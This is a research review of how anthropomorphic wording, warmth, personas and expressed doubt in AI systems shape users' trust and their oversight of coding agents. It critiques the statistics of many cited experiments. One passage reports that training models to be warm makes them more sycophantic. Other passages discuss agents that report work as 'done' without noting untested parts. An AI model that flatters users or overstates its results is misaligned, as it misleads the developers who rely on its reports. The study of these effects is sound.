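The original theory predicts that, despite this experience, developers will respond socially in their thousandth session as they did in their first, and will find the response hardest to resist when they are tired. An agent that edits a file and then asks "Approve?" is in the same position as the tutor that asked about its own teaching, so the theory also predicts that developers will judge the edit more kindly than if a separate review tool asked the same question in the same words. Heyselaar's result predicts little or no difference, at least for younger developers and plain wording.

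If novelty is the cause, the social response should be strongest in the first weeks with an agent and then fade, perhaps returning briefly when the product gets a new voice or persona. Research on chatbot conversations gives this some support. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work in which users became less polite to an AI system over an interaction, and faster than people do with each other. But in the chat logs analysed in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), use of "please" rose steeply after the first message and then fell, while thanks became more common up to the fourth turn. The suggested reason is that users start as if typing into a search engine and then slip into a more human style. These changes happened within single conversations, though, not over weeks, and someone can type "please" out of habit while still checking every line of code.

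Experienced Claude Code users turn on full auto-approve more often than newcomers do. If this were mainly a social response to the agent's friendliness, and that response faded over time, we would expect experienced users to turn it on less often. A more likely reason is that they have seen what the agent can do. A short-lived social response could still matter if it led newcomers to choose permissive settings and never revisit them.

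Gambino and colleagues expect daily users to develop separate habits for machines, which they then follow as mindlessly as the ones they learned with people. Studies that followed users over time suggest that these habits can weaken or strengthen social responses. Children's social responses to robots declined in one study, while in another a robot that adapted to each person drew stronger responses. A developer might learn to skip an agent's apology and look straight at the failed test, but might also learn that "All done" is usually true and stop opening the changed files.

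## What human features do to trust in automation

Developers may respond to a coding agent somewhat as they would to a colleague, but this weakens their oversight only if it raises their trust or changes what they do. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether human features have these effects by giving faces, names and voices to robots, simulated cars and decision aids, rather than to coding agents. The effects were mostly small, and showed up more in what people said than in what they did.

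### What trust rests on

Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that people base their trust in a machine on its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A developer might trust a coding agent because its last ten fixes worked, because it runs the tests before it reports, or because its makers meant it to help programmers.

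In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. They expect trust to matter most when a system is too complex to understand fully and nobody has time to weigh every option, conditions that fit the use of coding agents well. But time pressure and workload also affect how much people rely on a system. A developer who trusts an agent completely may still write a two-line fix by hand because describing it would take longer.

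A warm tone may add little if it mainly raises trust in purpose, because users may already believe the purpose is good. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that workers assume good intentions behind a machine sooner than they do in a stranger, and that people often expect a new machine to be perfect until they see it fail. But they also cite a criticism that Lee and See's approach neglects the relational side of newer automation. That approach was developed for autopilots and factory controllers, so it may understate the effect of tone.

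Human-likeness is one of many influences on trust, along with the user's expertise and the risk involved. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) write in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that reviews consistently find perceived reliability to be a primary cause of trust. Predictability also matters. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on a faulty system if they knew about the fault in advance. An agent that always gets time zones wrong may therefore keep more of a developer's trust than one that makes rarer but unpredictable mistakes.

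### Small and uneven effects

Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) combined 25 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without a face. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in results. That is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so about 62% of people who saw a face would score above the average of those who did not. The effects were larger in questionnaires and interviews than in behaviour such as task performance. Making the face more realistic mattered less than adding one.

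Later experiments have had mixed results. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) lists several. A photograph of a doctor made younger people trust a medical app more, but not older people. Human-like features did not change how people behaved with a simulated bomb-disposal robot or with a drone that searched for potholes. In an investment game, players preferred partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. People trusted one industrial robot less because they found its face distracting.

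*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports one of the better-known positive results. The experiment put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another used a car that could steer and control its own speed. The third group used the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris and spoke with a woman's voice. The experimenter read Iris's script aloud to the group with the nameless self-driving car, so both self-driving groups heard much the same information. Everyone answered questions about trust after the first of two drives. During the second, another car pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable.

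People with Iris stayed calmer in the crash than people with the nameless self-driving car, by 0.68 standard deviations on a measure that combined heart rate with how startled they looked on video. The two groups' answers about trust did not reliably differ. Waytz and colleagues combined all the measures into an overall trust score, and the Iris group's was 0.48 standard deviations higher. Carter and colleagues cite the experiment as showing higher self-reported trust, but that is true only in comparison with the ordinary car, which could not drive itself.

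Staying calm in a crash is also different from deciding to rely on a car. The closest measure of how carefully people monitored the car was how long they looked away from the road, but it was uninformative because both self-driving groups did so less than 3% of the time. People blamed Iris, its designers and its maker less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car and its makers, a result that may matter more for coding agents. This leniency was reasonable because the other driver had clearly caused the crash, but the experiment does not show whether people would be as lenient towards a named machine that was at fault. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the research was done through a grant with General Motors, which wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust such cars.

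*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. Human-likeness may not have caused the trust, though, because people who come to trust a robot may also start to see it as more human.

Only one of these studies varied wording alone. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, written in either human or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. The survey measured attitudes, and the wording described the products rather than coming from them, so a coding agent's use of "I" might have a different effect.

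### A voice that marked every error

Carter and colleagues propose an expectation model to explain these uneven results. In this model, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail. Users become more confident when their expectations prove right and less confident when they are surprised. A human-like cue improves the match between trust and performance only if it gives users information about the situation that helps them predict errors. Any other cue may raise trust at first, but the increase should disappear as users gain experience.

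In a test of the model, 98 students identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and the results of 93 were analysed. For each of 96 pictures, a program called SAM named the type of ship and its heading. The students accepted this advice or entered their own answer, then immediately learned whether they were right. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right half the time overall. All the students knew that SAM did poorly in haze and worse in fog.

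SAM appeared as a humanoid robot to some students and as a camera lens to others. Its voice was flat, inflected at random, or inflected informatively. In the informative version, SAM's pitch fell, as in a statement, when it was right and rose, as in a question, when it was wrong. Carter and colleagues told the students in this group what the inflections meant and had them practise telling them apart.

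| SAM's voice | Rated human-likeness | Self-reported trust | Telling good advice from bad (d') | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Informative inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The random inflection made SAM seem more human but did not help students tell good advice from bad. With the informative inflection, d', which measures this ability, more than doubled from 2.06 to 4.54. For someone with no leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice, that means handling about 99% of good and bad advice correctly instead of about 85%. Students with the informative voice also improved between the first 16 ships and the last 16, while the other two groups showed no clear improvement.

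The students who heard the flat voice were probably relying on the weather. A student who accepted everything in clear conditions, rejected everything in fog and guessed in haze would have a d' of about 1.9, close to the flat and random groups' scores. The informative voice also indicated whether SAM was wrong about a particular ship, which the weather could not. Developers have only rough equivalents of fog, such as an unfamiliar library or an unusually large change, so they depend more on the agent's reports. An agent that writes "All done!" in the same cheerful tone after both good and bad work is like SAM with random inflection.

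Showing students a picture of a humanoid robot instead of a lens did not change their self-reported trust, which averaged 4.93 with both pictures, or their ability to tell good advice from bad. But this was a weak test of human-likeness, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human than students who saw the lens did. The robot seemed more human only to 17 other people who compared the two pictures.

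The result for the random voice is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. For telling good advice from bad, the data favoured "no difference" between the random and flat voices by nearly five to one. For self-reported trust, the data barely favoured either answer. The trust ratings of 4.55 and 4.90 differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the overall effect in the Iris experiment, but groups of about 31 people are too small to show whether the difference is real. A meaningless human feature may therefore have raised people's stated trust in SAM without changing how well they used it. Every version of SAM also had a man's name and a recorded human voice, so the experiment could not show what those features add.

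The informative voice probably helped nearly as much as any such cue could, because it marked every error and never raised a false alarm. A real coding agent will miss some of its mistakes and sometimes say "I'm not sure" about correct code. The experiment also had no version that marked errors with something impersonal, such as a red light. Under the expectation model, a light should help too, though people might find a questioning tone easier to interpret. If the model is right, a plain "Refunds: not tested" should help a developer as much as a friendlier sentence with the same content, provided the developer notices it.

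Among students with the informative voice, those who said they trusted SAM more were also better at telling its good advice from its bad (a correlation of 0.57). Among students with the random voice, trust and this ability were unrelated. In other studies, a high trust score may therefore reflect good judgement about some systems but not others.

### Human-like agents that explain themselves

The CHI 2026 map's review of *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with opposite results on whether explanations and human-like cues build more trust together, as many designers expect. In an online experiment with 900 people, adding human-like cues to an agent that explained itself lowered trust. In a laboratory experiment with 57 people, participants trusted the agent with both features the most.

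*Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024) appears to be a registration of the same project, made before the data were complete. It planned four groups, whose shopping agents would have explanations, human-like features, both or neither. Participants would play a trust game with the agent, and the researchers would measure trust through participants' decisions and what they said. The human-like feature was probably a picture, because the registration's title originally had "Avatars" in place of "Anthropomorphism", and the CHI 2026 map mentions static avatars with text explanations. The results may therefore not apply to an agent's wording.

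Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to cognitive engagement, the mental effort people put into the task. On this account, people in a quiet laboratory take in both the face and the explanation, and the two support each other, while people online pay less attention and the face distracts them. The researchers tracked eye movements in the laboratory and linked the result to attention to social cues.

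Li and colleagues' account is plausible, but comparing the two experiments is not a good test of it. Laboratory and online studies differ in more than attention, since an experimenter may be in the next room and different kinds of people may take part. If the 57 participants were divided among the same four groups, each had about 14 people, and a difference between two groups would need to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Eye movements show where people looked, but someone may look longer at a face because they already like the agent. A better test would change engagement within a single setting, such as by asking half of the online participants a question about the explanation they are shown before they decide. If the account is right, the laboratory pattern should appear in that half.

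If it did, the same human-like cue could raise trust when a developer studies a plan and lower it when the developer skims a report. The effect on oversight would still be unclear, because explanations that raise trust in an agent may help the user spot bad decisions or may only make those decisions sound reasonable.

### How long a first impression lasts

The expectation model predicts that a superficial cue loses its effect as users learn what a system can do. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which people new to a robot trusted it more when it moved its head like a human, but not once they understood its abilities better.

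Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 240 people each did three kinds of task with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

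Participants carried some of their trust from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same, and outside the laboratory a system that does well at one job often does well at another. But the carry-over misled participants here, because the grammar and picture tasks called for very different levels of trust. Lee and See use the term "low functional specificity" for trusting a system as a whole instead of trusting each of its functions separately.

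Within each task, people learned in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. After round t, the ideal learner changes the estimate by

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. n₀ measures how firmly the person held the first estimate, as if it already rested on that many earlier rounds. If an ideal learner starts at 70% with an n₀ of 10 and the assistant gets the first answer wrong, the estimate falls by 0.7/11, or about 6 percentage points. Participants changed their estimates about half as much as the rule required.

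The more accurate people believed the assistant to be, the more often they let it answer, while those with more confidence in their own ability delegated less. People who were more inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy, as did those who knew more about AI. Developers who use coding agents may therefore start with higher estimates than most people.

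The experiment did not vary how the assistant talked, but its results suggest how long a boost in trust from a friendly voice could last. Suppose the voice adds 10 points to a user's first estimate, again with an n₀ of 10. After ten rounds of feedback, an ideal learner would keep 5 of those points. Someone who learns half as fast would keep about 7.5, and might carry 2 or 3 of them into the next kind of task.

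The boost could last even longer for a developer. Participants in this experiment and the students with the periscope saw the right answer after every decision, but a developer who accepts a faulty refund calculation may not learn of the error for weeks, and until then will count the calculation as one of the agent's successes.

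## What changes when a system says "I"

In an early test of the word "I", Huang and colleagues (2000) ran a telephone auction in which 48 people used a voice system that either called itself "I" or avoided the word by using the passive voice. People responded better to "I" when the system used recorded human speech, and better to the passive voice when the speech was synthetic. "I" may therefore help a system only if it otherwise sounds human enough. A coding agent is hard to place because it usually has no voice but writes as fluently as a person. The experiment was also small, and people can respond well to a system without relying on it more.

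### The same answers with and without "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger test, with 2,165 American adults and a simulated chatbot. Each person asked it 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as the dose of an antibiotic or whether milk is safe two days after its date. Everyone got the same answers, except that half the participants read "Here's what I found" before each one and the other half read "Here's what the system found". About half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

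After each answer, people rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. Averaged over the five topics, "I" had no reliable effect on any of these ratings. It also made no difference to how trustworthy people found the system at the end. Cohn and colleagues had expected "I" to make the system seem more human, but it did not.

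Medication was the only topic on which "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk. On careers it did the reverse, and on health, travel and cooking it changed neither rating reliably. The coefficients for "I" are +0.05 for accuracy and −0.05 for risk on medication, and −0.04 and +0.05 on careers. Under the usual coding, these measure the distance from the midpoint between the two wordings, so the full gap between "I" and "the system" is twice as large, which is still tiny. If 50% of the people who read "the system" rated a medication answer highly for accuracy, about 52.5% of those who read "I" would. Adding the synthetic voice had about twice that effect on perceived accuracy, averaged over all the topics.

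Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert on medication but made its career advice sound like an opinion. They call the first explanation speculative, and chance could explain much of the pattern. The accuracy analysis also appears to overstate its precision. Its standard error for "I", a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is 0.004, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 in the analyses of the other two ratings. The same people gave all three ratings and differed from each other by similar amounts on each, so the small figure is probably a calculation mistake. With standard errors like those in the risk analysis, the accuracy result for medication would still be statistically significant, but the one for careers would be borderline. One topic in five is weak support for Cohn and colleagues' advice that designers consider alternatives to "I".

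The most useful rating for oversight is whether people said they would check the answer elsewhere. The results are consistent with only a small average effect. If half of the people who read "the system" said they would check, the share among those who read "I" would probably be between 45% and 52%. However, saying this takes no effort, and the experiment didn't require anyone to check.

The experiment may also have given "I" little chance to have an effect. Participants saw the same opening 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues think participants may have learned to ignore it. A coding agent more often puts "I" in the part of the message that matters, as in "I rounded the expected total wrongly." "The system found" also still presents the software as something that finds things, so the experiment did not compare a conversational register with a fully plain one.

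Participants who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more, whichever version they used. This may not show that human-like cues raise trust, because one of the five items in the human-likeness score was a rating of the system's competence. People who thought it was competent would score high on both measures.

### Doubt in the first person

The pronoun seems to matter more when the system uses it to express doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and lightly edited them. Everyone could search the web before choosing a final answer.

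One group saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half the answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed these phrases at random, so correct and wrong answers were equally likely to include one. A fourth group worked without the AI. The final sample was 404 people.

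| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Intention to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no doubt. Impersonal expressions of doubt had effects in the same direction, but they were smaller and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has a stronger effect. But when they compared the two wordings directly, the only reliable difference was in people's intention to use the system. The differences of about three points in agreement and five in accuracy could be due to chance.

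The wordings differed in more than the pronoun. Some first-person answers used "I would guess", while all the impersonal ones used "it seems like". "I would guess" sounds less certain, which might account for part of any difference.

How people treated individual answers was more complicated. Every question had two possible answers, so choosing the correct one when the AI was wrong meant rejecting its answer. The results can therefore be analyzed in the same way as the earlier example of approving an agent's actions. The last two columns below are approximations calculated from the published averages. A higher d' means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a higher c means they were more reluctant to reject anything.

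| Group and type of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In both groups, expressions of doubt mainly made people more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The placement of these phrases was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so they could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others.

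When answers expressed doubt, impersonal wording had the larger effect. It cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person wording cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The first-person group did better overall partly because it was more careful with answers that expressed no doubt, rejecting 43.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt.

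"I'm not sure" may reduce over-reliance more than "It's not clear" because it describes the system rather than the question. Learning that the system is fallible gives users a reason to check its next answer too, while learning that one question was hard does not. Participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This is still a hypothesis that needs a proper test, because each group had only about 90 people and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

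How human the AI seemed does not appear to have played a part, since all three groups with access to it rated its human-likeness nearly the same, between 3.00 and 3.13 out of 5. People also still over-relied on the AI a good deal when it expressed doubt. On the questions it got wrong, people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time. Both groups whose AI gave warnings did worse than that, even when the wrong answer came with a warning.

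Kim and colleagues warn that the first person might also strengthen a message of confidence. They could not test this because their experiment had no confident version. But they describe an experiment by Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) that varied whether an assistant called ShapeBot referred to itself as "I" or "ShapeBot", and whether it said it "thinks" or "knows" something. Both changes affected how much people relied on it.

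### Confidence outweighs the pronoun

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) allows a rough comparison of the two influences. In its experiment, people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer to a question after seeing only the phrase that introduced the answer.

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "With high certainty it's" | 92% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
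| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Reliance changed by about 90 percentage points when the wording went from certain to doubtful, but by four points or less when it went from "I" to impersonal at a similar level of confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so four points would be a single person. This kind of task exaggerates the importance of confidence because people have nothing else to judge by, whereas a developer can also look at the code.

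The same phrase does not always have the same effect. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar trivia game to find out what else affects reliance. Players saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI or say they would look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

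One experiment varied how confident the AI usually was. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an AI that was usually very certain than when it came from one that was usually unsure. In another experiment, people relied more on replies about subjects that involve calculation than on equally confident replies about subjects such as law. "I think this works" might therefore make a developer cautious if the coding agent usually writes "Done!", but reassure them if it hedges everything. If people treat code like calculation, they may also rely more on a coding agent's replies than on legal answers worded with the same confidence.

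The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one AI's replies, which raised reliance by 1.7 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the AI as more competent and people who saw it as less competent. That difference reflects people's opinions of the AI rather than the effect of adding a greeting, and people already inclined to rely on the AI may have rated it as more competent. Because the greetings contained warmth as well as "I", the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the pronoun.

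Zhou and colleagues left unqualified statements such as "The answer is" out of their experiments because earlier work had shown that people rarely override them. If users respond to coding agents the same way, "Bug fixed" is a confident message even without "I" or a word such as "certainly". Plain wording that omits the agent's doubts could then leave users more confident than before.

### Newer experiments on doubt

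Experiments from 2026 have mostly supported the finding that doubt reduces reliance, but they add little about the pronoun. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) asked people to accept or refuse an AI's moves on a game board. They accepted about 79% of wrong moves when the AI's messages were "Generic" and about 57% when they were "Described", a drop of 21.2 percentage points, although the AI seemed equally confident in both versions. "Hedged" messages reduced acceptance by another 20.7 points, a drop that was only just statistically significant, and made the AI seem much less confident.

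If the labels mean what they suggest, describing a move helped people about as much as hedging did, without making the AI sound less sure of itself. People who read the hedged messages made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board. This is a better result than the one with random doubts in the medical experiment, because people became better at separating good moves from bad ones, by 15.9 points, and did not just reject more of both.

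*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found weaker effects with indicators that showed a chatbot's confidence. People trusted an answer only slightly more when the indicator showed high confidence. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, a wrong answer with high confidence lowered their trust in the chatbot more than a right answer with low confidence did. This fits the expectation model behind the periscope experiment, in which surprises lower trust.

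In interviews for the same work, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and some changed their interpretation partway through. One person wanted the chatbot to mark the exact part of an answer that was doubtful. This could show a developer which line to read first, but more detailed marking does not always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, agreed with the AI more often. Whether or not the AI was right, they were also more confident in their own answers than people who saw uncertainty in one of the other formats.

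These results help explain why "I'm not sure this is right" may not help a developer much at the end of a long report. The developer would still have to work out whether the doubt concerns the whole change or one function, and whether it means a test failed or nobody ran one.

### Descriptions written by other people

A system can call itself "I", or a journalist or advertiser can say it "thinks" and "decides". Several large experiments have tested the second kind of language and found little effect on trust or behaviour, though the words did not come from the system itself.

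In Inie and Druga's survey, people chose between a product with a human-like description and one with a plain description. When they thought of themselves as users, they picked the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. Human-like descriptions had an advantage for recommendation systems and personal assistants, though. The preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants remained when Inie and Druga changed the kind of human-like language used for each product.

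Some people misunderstood the plain descriptions. One product was described as using "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a participant said they would trust it with their data more than any AI. The plain wording was more precise, but the participant did not realise that it described the same technology.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested longer texts in an experiment with 815 people. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can measure support for either the absence or the presence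 of an effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

After reading articles about the dangers of AI, a separate group of 97 people viewed its effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. A single reading session could therefore change people's opinions, and the content of the articles mattered more than whether they used human-like language. But the survey was about AI in general, and someone's opinion on whether AI will replace teachers is weak evidence of whether they will read an agent's changes to `checkout.py`.

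*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to measuring use. People watched short videos that presented language models in different ways, and the videos changed which mental capacities they thought the models had. In a follow-up, 604 participants then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was sometimes wrong. The videos did not change their overall reliance on Theta. People can evidently see a model as having more of a mind without relying on it more, so human-like cues do not necessarily weaken oversight.

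### One bug fix in five messages

The messages "I've fixed the bug" and "Patch applied to line 42; tests not run" differ in pronoun use, confidence and information. Intermediate messages make these differences easier to separate.

| Message | Contains "I" | Claim about the bug | Information to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've fixed the bug." | Yes | Fixed | None |
| "Bug fixed." | No | Fixed | None |
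| "I may have fixed the bug." | Yes | Possibly fixed | None |
| "I've applied a patch to line 42. I haven't run the tests." | Yes | None | Line number, tests not run |
| "Patch applied to line 42; tests not run." | No | None | Line number, tests not run |

"I've fixed the bug" and "Bug fixed" differ only in the pronoun. Cohn and colleagues come closest to isolating this difference, since the answers they compared were otherwise identical, and they found almost no effect. Removing "I" here would probably barely change how much developers check. The same is probably true of the last two messages in the table, although Kim and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that "I haven't run the tests" makes a developer slightly more wary of the agent in general.

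"I may have fixed the bug" keeps the pronoun but expresses less confidence than "I fixed the bug." Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of this kind of change by adding doubt to some answers without changing their content. Their results suggest that developers would check the patch more closely or reject it more often, whether or not it was good. This would help developers rely on the agent appropriately only if it expressed doubt more often about bad patches than about good ones.

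The experiments on "I" did not isolate the effect of information, because they either kept the content of the answers the same or hid the answers. The best evidence on that effect comes from the informative voice in the periscope experiment, and perhaps from the described moves in the board game, though neither involved code. Still, the likely benefit of reporting "tests not run" does not depend on how the developer feels about the agent, because the developer can run the tests and see whether they pass.

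Information and confidence are hard to separate completely, since "tests not run" will also make most developers less sure that the bug is gone. An experiment could address this with an additional message that gives reassuring information, such as "Patch applied to line 42; all 42 tests pass." If information helps, developers should check less after this message when the tests cover the bug, and more after "tests not run". If they check more after both, the detail has made them more cautious in general without helping them decide when to check.

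The use of "I" would be a poor basis for choosing among these messages. A rule against it would allow "Bug fixed" but forbid "I haven't run the tests", from which the developer learns that the tests still need to be run.

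## What warmth, names and personality add

A system's use of the word "I" seems to have little effect on how much people rely on it, but a persona can also include a name, a friendly manner and a confident tone. Researchers have mostly tested these features on chatbots. One team tested personalities on a working coding agent, but with only 14 developers.

### Three personalities for one coding agent

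In *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026) asked software developers at a large technology company to refactor code, tidying its structure without changing what it does. Each developer worked with three versions of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. One kept its default style, and the other two followed written profiles based on a standard model of human personality. The "Cautious Guardian" was conscientious and prone to worry, while the "Decision Builder" was outgoing, open to new ideas and calm.

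| Average per session, unless stated | Default | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Risk warnings | 2.21 | 5.64 | 2.71 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2.64 |
| Developers' trust rating | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.36 |
| Developers who preferred this version | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in average trust between the versions. Half of the developers liked the confident Decision Builder best, but four of the 14 thought its confidence was reckless and lost trust in it. Three found the Cautious Guardian too thorough. Two rated all the versions poorly, and one had no clear preference.

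With 14 people, a study like this has a good chance of detecting only a large difference in trust, around 0.8 standard deviations. It would probably miss an effect as big as the one Iris's name and voice had on overall trust in a simulated car. Among similar developers, the share who prefer the Decision Builder could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%, and the share who find it reckless from 8% to 58%. But the study shows that the same confident manner can please some developers and alarm others, so an average that shows no change may hide strong reactions in both directions.

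The clearest differences between the two profiles were in what the agent did. The Cautious Guardian's profile called for four or five detailed validation steps and warnings about what could go wrong. The Decision Builder's profile called for two or three steps and confident language with little hedging. A developer who receives five suggested checks knows more about where to look than one who receives three, whatever the tone. So even a clear difference in trust would not have shown that personality as a style caused it. The study also provides little evidence about friendliness, because both profiles set agreeableness at the midpoint of the scale.

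Garg and colleagues suggest letting users customise the personality. This would probably make users happier, but it might not make them more careful. If developers chose the version they liked best, half of this group would pick the agent that gave the fewest validation steps and expressed the least doubt. The study can't show whether that would matter. All 42 sessions ended with working code that passed its tests, so nobody had a faulty change to catch, and the researchers did not measure how closely anyone checked the code.

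Making a model warmer can also unintentionally change its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The instructions for rewriting the training answers called for reassurance, an informal style and an inclusive "we", but also required that every fact be preserved and code blocks be left unchanged. The trained models evidently became less reliable anyway. If coding agents respond to training in the same way, users of a warm agent would have more mistakes to find, even if they checked its work just as carefully.

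### How much trust warmth buys

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 115 people, mostly around student age, chatted with versions of a Google model about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Each person had 18 interactions, for a total of more than 2,000. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 people. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level.

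| Quality | Trust, minimal to medium | Trust, minimal to maximal | Human-likeness, minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +2.31 | No reliable effect |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | +0.49 |

All the ratings used seven-point scales. Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, while warmth did far more to make the chatbot seem human. Competence greatly increased trust without making the chatbot seem more human, so one can evidently change without the other.

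Most of the trust gained from warmth came from the increase to medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal added almost nothing. People may have been marking down a cold chatbot more than rewarding a warm one. If so, the effect of warmth in a coding agent would depend on whether developers read "Test failed" as cold or neutral. Adding enthusiastic praise to an already pleasant style would probably gain little further trust.

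Warmth also seems to have raised trust about equally at every level of competence. If so, it makes trust a slightly worse guide to performance, because friendliness helps a bad chatbot as much as a good one. The harm would be small in this experiment, since people could easily tell the competent versions from the incompetent ones. Developers often can't judge competence from code that looks right, so they might give more weight to an agent's manner. However, the researchers varied competence by telling the chatbot how much of it to express, so part of competence's large effect on trust may also reflect how capable the chatbot sounded.

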